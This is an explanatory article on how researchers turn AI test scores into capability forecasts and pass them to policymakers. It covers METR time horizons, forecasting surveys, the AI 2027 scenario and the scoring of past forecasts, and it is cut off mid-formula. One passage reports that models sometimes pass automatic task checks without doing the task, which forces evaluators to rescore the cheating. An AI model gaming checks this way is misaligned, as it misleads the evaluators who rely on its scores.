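# How AI researchers communicate capability forecasts to policymakers, and why their warnings are dismissed

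## What a capability forecast is and who passes it to whom

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked 169 people for forecasts of this kind. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. A system reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

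Neither group was unusually careless. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reported that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score. But a minister who took either group's advice in 2022 would have planned for too late a date.

AI researchers now present forecasts to parliaments, ministries and newspapers, often as warnings, and their listeners often dismiss them. Some of those dismissals were right. It helps to know exactly what the researcher claimed when judging a dismissal, because a single briefing usually contains several kinds of claim.

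### Four kinds of statement

1. A measurement: this model scored X on this test.
2. A forecast: models will score Y by a given date.
3. A claim about consequences: once models can do that, this harm becomes possible.
4. A recommendation: so the government should do Z.

The Olympiad result is a measurement. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems within the contest's 4.5 hours, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the same criteria they use for students. However, Google DeepMind had trained this version further on mathematical reasoning, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added some general hints to its instructions. The coordinators confirmed the answers but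 did not examine the system that produced them. A year earlier, the company's systems had scored 28 points, a silver, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days, so the two scores alone leave out most of the change.

To turn a test score into a forecast date, a researcher has to add things that the test does not supply. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint that audits the public record of AI progress, lists at least three: a precise target, an axis along which to extrapolate (such as calendar time or the computing power used in training), and a rule for deciding when a system has crossed the threshold. The Olympiad question had an unusually good rule because a gold medal has a cut-off score, but most of what governments want to know about has no such cut-off.

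The third statement requires knowledge of the world outside the test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, four researchers at the policy institute RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separate three moments that listeners tend to treat as one. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built the system. Later, people build it into products and ordinary work. Later still, the effects become visible in productivity, employment or national security. The researchers point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Language models drafted most of the paper's prose, which the researchers then checked and revised.

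A recommendation needs more again, and a little algebra shows how much. Let *p* be the probability of some harm if the government does nothing, *q* the probability if it acts, *L* the loss if the harm occurs and *C* the cost of acting. On a plain comparison of expected costs, acting is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

A forecast helps estimate *p* but not the other three quantities. Of these, *q* is often the hardest to estimate because it depends on whether the proposed law would work. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decisionmaker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. They think this is partly why decisionmakers have underused forecasts.

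Someone can accept a measurement and still reject the recommendation that follows, as in the case of biological weapons. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That result is a measurement, though a weak one. A researcher might add that next year's models will help more (a forecast), that people without training could then make a weapon (a consequence), and that the law should therefore require outside testing before any release (a recommendation).

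An official who believes every test result may still oppose the law. She may doubt that written advice gets a novice through the laboratory work, or accept that it does but consider the companies' own safeguards sufficient. She may also accept everything about the danger but object that a testing requirement burdens a start-up more than the largest firms. She disputes none of the test results in any of these cases, so a researcher who responds with more data has misunderstood her objection. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently or have different options.

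The same confusion can also happen in reverse. Someone who dislikes the proposed law may look for faults in the test, since those are easier to argue about in public than values.

### Warnings, hype and other terms

A warning is a forecast of possible harm that someone offers so that others will act on it. A false alarm is a warning after which the harm does not occur, even if the warning was justified. The warner may have been wrong, or people may have listened in time and prevented the harm. Or the warner may have correctly put the chance of harm at one in ten, in which case no harm should follow nine times out of ten.

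Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it distinguishes careful forecasts from careless ones. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them occur. A long run of surprises like the Olympiad result would show that a forecaster was poorly calibrated, but that result alone does not discredit anyone who said 2.3%, because events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries. This check is not available for the most consequential forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has a track record on an event that happens only once.

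Hype is a claim, whether frightening or hopeful, that exaggerates what a technology does or will soon do. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, instead defines a claim about AI performance or capability as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, even if it turns out to be true. By her definition, a person who announced in 2022, with no evidence, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was hyping, even though the prediction was right. Her definition is easier to apply on the day of the claim, when nobody can yet know whether it exaggerates. It also covers small slips of language. One of her examples is describing a model as understanding language when it had scored well on a multiple-choice benchmark.

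A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this definition with the caveat that a system's score depends heavily on the particular examples in the test.

"Frontier model" means one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the term refers to different systems from year to year. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) uses the term for highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, though it concedes that none of its approaches to an exact legal definition seems fully satisfying. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines the term by capability alone. A legislator who hears "frontier model" in a briefing can reasonably take it to mean "new" or "hazardous",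 and the speaker may not notice which meaning the legislator has understood.

The trouble is worse with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some definitions require performance on economically valuable tasks, others the ability to pursue goals without human direction, and others the ability to automate AI research. Some scholars think that frontier models already qualify, while others doubt that anyone will ever build AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. A date for AGI without a definition is hardly a forecast, because nobody could later say whether it came true.

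### Two errors, and who pays for them

A government that receives a warning can err by ignoring it when it is true or acting on it when it is false. AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

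Ignoring a true warning and acting on a false one harm different people. If the government ignores a true warning, the people harmed might be victims of an attack or workers who lose their jobs before any support exists. The officials suffer some of the harm too, because anyone can later look up who received the warning. If the government acts on a false warning, Sarma and colleagues expect the harm to fall on start-ups, which can't afford compliance as easily as large incumbents can, on developers who publish their models openly, and on people who would have used defensive tools or inventions that never appeared. Few in this last group will ever know what they missed. The RAND researchers argue that these harms are easy to underrate beside a vivid catastrophe because they are diffuse and slow.

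That describes the view afterwards. Beforehand, the decision can look quite different to the person making it, because the companies that would bear the cost of a new rule can already lobby against it, while the people a future harm would hurt do not yet know who they are. Which of the two pressures is stronger probably varies with the issue.

The two errors also differ in how often a sensible policy produces them. Suppose a measure would halve a 5% risk. By the inequality above, it is worth adopting if the loss is more than forty times the cost. Yet in more than nineteen cases out of twenty, the official who adopts it will see no harm occur, and her opponents will call the warning a false alarm. A record full of false alarms is therefore compatible with good judgment, but also with bad judgment, because the same inequality can justify almost any expense if someone makes *L* large enough.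 Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, the case for precaution can be used to defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

### Senders, carriers and receivers

Researchers inside AI companies see new models first and have much of the best data on how much AI already speeds up AI research. They want recognition for their work, and many want governments to take the risks seriously. Their employers want to sell the models, which is why outsiders discount what these researchers say.

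Academics want publications, grants and the freedom to criticise. They are closer to industry than they appear, because many leading academics receive substantial money from technology companies, as Thais notes. She adds that funders who expect quick returns reward researchers for overstating the speed and novelty of their work.

Independent evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, want access to models, and they want tests that can still distinguish between strong systems. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work. They want to access models before release and produce findings that their ministers will use.

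Forecasters, whether at research groups or on public platforms such as Metaculus, want questions precise enough for someone to score later. They do not necessarily persuade even each other. In the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues gave specialists and superforecasters four months to discuss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

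Campaigners want a decision, which may be a pause in development or the defeat of a bill, and they choose their forecasts accordingly.

A sender's profession does not determine how they use evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the study of science policy between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a preferred policy, and honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice. Its data are the citations in 2,664 public comments that businesses, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and others sent to US federal agencies about possible AI rules. Relative to the length of their comments, businesses supplied less evidence than the other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This runs against the common fear that companies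 bury regulators in technical material. The findings are good evidence about public comments, but they do not cover private briefings, which leave no citations to count.

Carriers pass forecasts from the senders to the people with power. Journalists want a story that readers will follow, and Thais observes that some lack the technical background to describe AI accurately even when the researcher has been precise. A legislator's staff want something short enough to use in a hearing. Advisers want an option that their minister can defend.

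Carriers can also change the kind of statement they pass on. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the evidence dilemma from an earlier edition of their work and uses it to argue for public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. California's inference may well be sound, but a reader who first met the dilemma in that report could easily attribute the inference to the scientists.

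The forecasts go to legislators, ministers and officials. Legislators want to answer their voters and to pass or stop particular bills. Ministers have budgets to divide and will take the blame if something goes wrong. Officials write the detailed rules and want material that will hold up if someone challenges those rules in court. In a survey of former US environmental regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, and a probability of catastrophe by 2040 provides little of either.

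In practice, these roles overlap. Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on its drafts, as do reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Companies that send forecasts and governments that receive them therefore both contribute to the report before ministers read it.

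A capability forecast starts when someone scores a model and someone, perhaps the same person, projects the scores to a future date. Policymakers usually cannot wait until that date to see how accurate the forecast was. It reaches them as a sentence, a percentage or a chart, in testimony, a staff memo or a newspaper. They consider who sent it and what the sender sells, remember earlier predictions that failed, and notice that other experts disagree. If they still believe the forecast, they need a bill, a budget and enough votes to act on it.

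## How researchers turn measurements into forecasts

Researchers turn test scores into predicted dates by extending a trend line, asking people for probabilities, or writing a detailed story of how the next few years might go. Many published forecasts mix these methods, so an error in one can affect another.

### Extending a trend line

METR, an independent evaluator, publishes a chart that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the most famous in AI. It plots the time horizon of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

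METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals averaging about five years' experience, asks them to work as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times for each task. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

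The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))),

which simplifies to 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). METR picks the values of *h* and β that best match the model's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

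The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, the model should complete a one-hour task about 82% of the time and a 48-hour task about 30% of the time. The gap between horizons at different success rates probably explains why Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, while METR's chart showed horizons of several hours.

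Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so the forecast is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon today, *t* is now the time that has passed since then, and *d* is the doubling time.

Suppose an official had asked in January 2026 how long a task AI could complete a year after Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest model in METR's table. METR (2026), published that month, lists the model at 320 minutes, which serves as *H*₀. The same post gives three values for *d*, depending on how far back the fit begins.

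| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach one working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 32 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 21 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours | 14 months |

The one-year forecasts differ fivefold only because they use different sets of older models. The two-year forecasts differ 23-fold, from less than two weeks of full-time work to nearly ten months.

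An error in the starting value matters less because it shifts every forecast date by the same amount. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four, or roughly two doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is a shift of about nine months. An error in *d*, by contrast, grows with every year of the forecast. In another January post (METR, 2026), one of the original study's main authors accordingly defends the slope of the long-run trend but disclaims the exact figure for any single model, and admits to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

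Forecasters have to choose which doubling time to use in the formula. A trend fitted to models since 2019 draws on more history but gives weight to models that nobody would build now. A trend fitted to models since 2024 follows recent progress more closely but rests on fewer than a dozen models. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. The older versions of GPT-4 came out weaker on the new tasks and GPT-5 came out stronger, so the line between them became steeper.

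### Where the measurement breaks

METR measures the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of them. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

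The human times are noisy. METR calculated in March that, in 80% of cases, a single person's time falls within a factor of three of the task's true length and an estimated time falls within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to under eight, though METR warns that the correction is also very uncertain.

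Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve, which raises its estimates for long tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

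On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure and the doubling times in the table above predate the correction.

A few tasks can move the result even further. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done exceptionally well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

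Estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. A model may pass the automatic check without doing the task, so METR's reviewers examine suspicious attempts and rescore them. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on the scoring. The choice of fitting window makes much less difference to a forecast over one year.

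In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so a trend line that starts there includes the easier range, which may explain part of the fast growth since 2023.

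Some of these problems weaken the forecast more than others. METR found that most reasonable changes to its statistics leave the results within the original, very wide intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, so a twofold error at either end barely changes the long-run slope, but it can easily create or hide an acceleration over six months. After Opus 4.6 came out with twice the horizon of a model only two months older, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

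### What a horizon does not say about jobs

METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any office. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Most real work involves other people and has no automatic check of success. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less.

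A manager also can't use a 50% horizon to decide which tasks to delegate, because the 50% is an average over tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unless the manager knows in advance which tasks the model can do reliably, someone has to check all of its work. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

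OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the models. These percentages rest on OpenAI's own estimates, but its researchers actually needed the tasks done.

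Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate the length of task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is widening. The current task lengths support him. In October, agents at OpenAI had even odds of completing tasks of around two to four hours, whereas METR's suite had become unreliable months earlier because models were passing tasks that take most of a day. The growth gives sceptics less support, since agents doubled their success on the shorter tasks within seven months and nearly tripled it on the longer ones. For an official who needs to know what AI can do in an office today, the OpenAI figures deserve more weight, but METR's longer record is still the better guide to the rate of change over several years.

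METR has tried to close the gap with an updated set of results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend fitted to tasks that a computer can mark may therefore reveal little about work that depends on judgment.

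### Whether the trend will hold

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. Progress could slow if developers run short of data, money or electricity, or it could speed up if AI systems accelerate the research that produces their successors.

In that case each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 131 days and the pace stays constant, ten doublings would take 3.6 years and lengthen a horizon of 320 minutes to more than two and a half years of full-time work. The same ten doublings would take 2.3 years if each were a tenth shorter than the last, and 5.7 years if each were a tenth longer. The first few doublings look much alike in all three cases, so the cases are hard to distinguish with current data.

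Forecasters have to estimate this change of pace numerically anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model with a parameter of this kind to estimate when AI will fully automate coding. According to METR's author, changing that parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some direct evidence in November 2026. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but were very uncertain about that share. They saw no major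 obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The doubling in pace is hard to check from outside. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, and one employee's gain on one task does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

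Some researchers extrapolate the inputs to AI instead of its test results. The best-known example is the Biological Anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and projected when developers could afford to train a system on a comparable scale. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050, and later updates that assumed faster growth moved the central estimate to about 2030. In their RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude and that nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence.

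The first objection matters because an error in the estimate shifts the forecast date further when computing power grows more slowly. A thousandfold error is ten doublings. Computing power for training the leading models has recently grown fourfold to sixfold a year, and at that rate the error moves the date by four or five years. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the same error would move the date by twenty years.

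### Asking experts and forecasters

The second method is to ask people for forecasts, because they can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a new law, a war over chip factories or an unpublished laboratory result.

An organiser writes a precise question about an event, chooses a panel, and asks each member how likely the event is by a given year, or by which year it has a 50% chance of happening. The organiser usually reports the median answer. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep their questions open so people can revise their answers as news arrives, and they reward accuracy. These methods produce a range of dates with probabilities, which is closer to what a planner needs than a line on a chart. Panel members can also explain their reasons, although few people who read the headline number ever see them.

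Small changes to a survey question can shift the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The RAND researchers attribute the 69-year gap partly to wording and partly to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Different phrasings moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same. A minister who hears only that "experts say 2047" can't tell how much that date depends on how the question was asked.

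Metaculus avoids some of this ambiguity by setting exact conditions for settling each question. But such conditions usually describe something narrower than what people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platform's dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. They add that people who bet real money on distant events must tie it up for years. They also warn that in a thinly traded market, a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price to influence public opinion.

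A survey of AI researchers may lean optimistic about progress because people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to work on it. Some analyses of older predictions found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. That pattern rests on limited data, and recent answers don't fit it neatly. The median forecast in the same survey moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 a year later.

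A median can also hide how much a panel disagrees. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said 81%, and another quarter said 30%. Superforecasters may not be able to settle such disagreements because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events decades away.

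### Writing a scenario

Scenario writers describe the events leading to an outcome as a minister would see them, which a probability cannot do. They begin with the present, choose a plausible next development, work out how companies and governments would respond, and repeat until they reach an ending. The resulting story may contain many dates but does not have to include a probability.

The most prominent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research inside one leading company, and progress accelerates until the systems far surpass people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drafted the scenario in segments that each covered a few months of the story, ran role-playing exercises to see how people in government and industry might react, and collected comments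 from outside experts. They supported the main steps with separate numerical forecasts, one of which extrapolated METR's time horizon. Sarma and colleagues call the scenario the most detailed public account of the view that present methods, with more computing power and help from AI, will produce AGI by around 2030.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine and remember, but less likely to come true, because every added event is another thing that has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have occurred, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the ending is more likely than not.

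The title caused a related misunderstanding. The authors have explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were later. Someone who gives the event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030 considers 2027 the most likely year but still sees an 80% chance that it won't happen then. Their cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2030, which is their median.

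The scenario gives dates for many of its predictions, so people can check them as time passes. Its authors were among the first to do so, grading the predictions for 2025 early in 2026. They estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative descriptions to be on schedule. At a constant 65% of that pace, the events of December 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029. The authors deserve credit for publishing a result that counted against them, but they were grading their own work, and they had more room for judgment on the qualitative descriptions than on the numbers.

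Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Naam finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues from METR's findings at Anthropic that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.)

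Both may be right, because they compare different parts of *AI 2027* with reality. Naam looks at what agents finish on their own, and thezvi at how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and an assistant can speed up research even if it can't do long tasks alone. The speed of research matters more to the plot than the length of any one task, which favours thezvi's comparison. However, his evidence comes from one company, most of it is secret, and the apparent doubling may partly reflect a slow earlier period.

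Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should worry less about whether a scenario is probable. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would require preparation, then work out what they would need. By this standard, *AI 2027* can be useful even to someone who gives it a 5% chance, because officials who plan for it have to ask who would notice if AI research began to accelerate inside a company and what powers they would have to respond.

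This argument has a limit, because a government cannot prepare equally for every scenario that somebody finds plausible. Planning takes fairly little money or effort, but a law or a large budget takes much more. The government eventually has to decide which scenarios deserve more money, and for that it needs at least rough probabilities. The RAND researchers' remedy is to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change if the government invested more or reached an agreement with another country.

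Surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and researchers take some reassurance from this agreement, treating it as a stronger signal than any one method. But the methods are not fully independent. *AI 2027* builds on METR's trend, and survey respondents and Metaculus users can look at the same chart before they answer. If METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, the error may spread to all of these forecasts and make them agree. Independent teams could look for such errors by rebuilding the influential forecasting models and testing their assumptions, but Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had done this systematically.

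## How forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have scored

Several groups have checked forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. The most common error was underestimating progress on benchmarks. Forecasts about money, public opinion and other things outside the laboratory were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### The 2021 forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of AI progress on MATH and three other benchmarks. The forecasts were made on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, giving a central estimate and a range of likely scores. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first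 year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from secondary school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

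When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A system scored above 50% three years earlier than they forecast.

That system was Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, and its score was published on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Progress on a benchmark can come in jumps, so the best score on any one date depends partly on when a company publishes. But the forecasters also missed on MMLU, and both results were far out in the tails of the ranges they had given.

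Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters, or whether Hypermind's software had limited them to ranges that were too narrow. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, replied that a wider range might have fixed his MMLU forecast, but he was 90% sure it would not have fixed his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, using software without those limits. They gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be lower than what Minerva had already scored in 2022.

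He suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But few researchers had written their predictions down, so his evidence was only anecdotal.

The next year's results changed Steinhardt's mind. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell near the middle of his range, and that the MMLU result was also within his range. Metaculus forecasters did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year running, even though they had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's published reasoning.

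Steinhardt concluded that specialists can forecast benchmarks reasonably well when they have to commit to numbers and have a small incentive to be right. The pessimistic opinions he remembered from the year before came from hallway conversations. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, since specialists who volunteer a forecast are probably more likely to be good at it. His comparison also covers only two benchmarks. Still, an official who wants a specialist's view could easily ask for a written probability instead of an impression.

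### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold, also covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

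By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or the Olympiad, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
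| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

To judge how bad such numbers are, forecasters use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The usual one for yes/no questions is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

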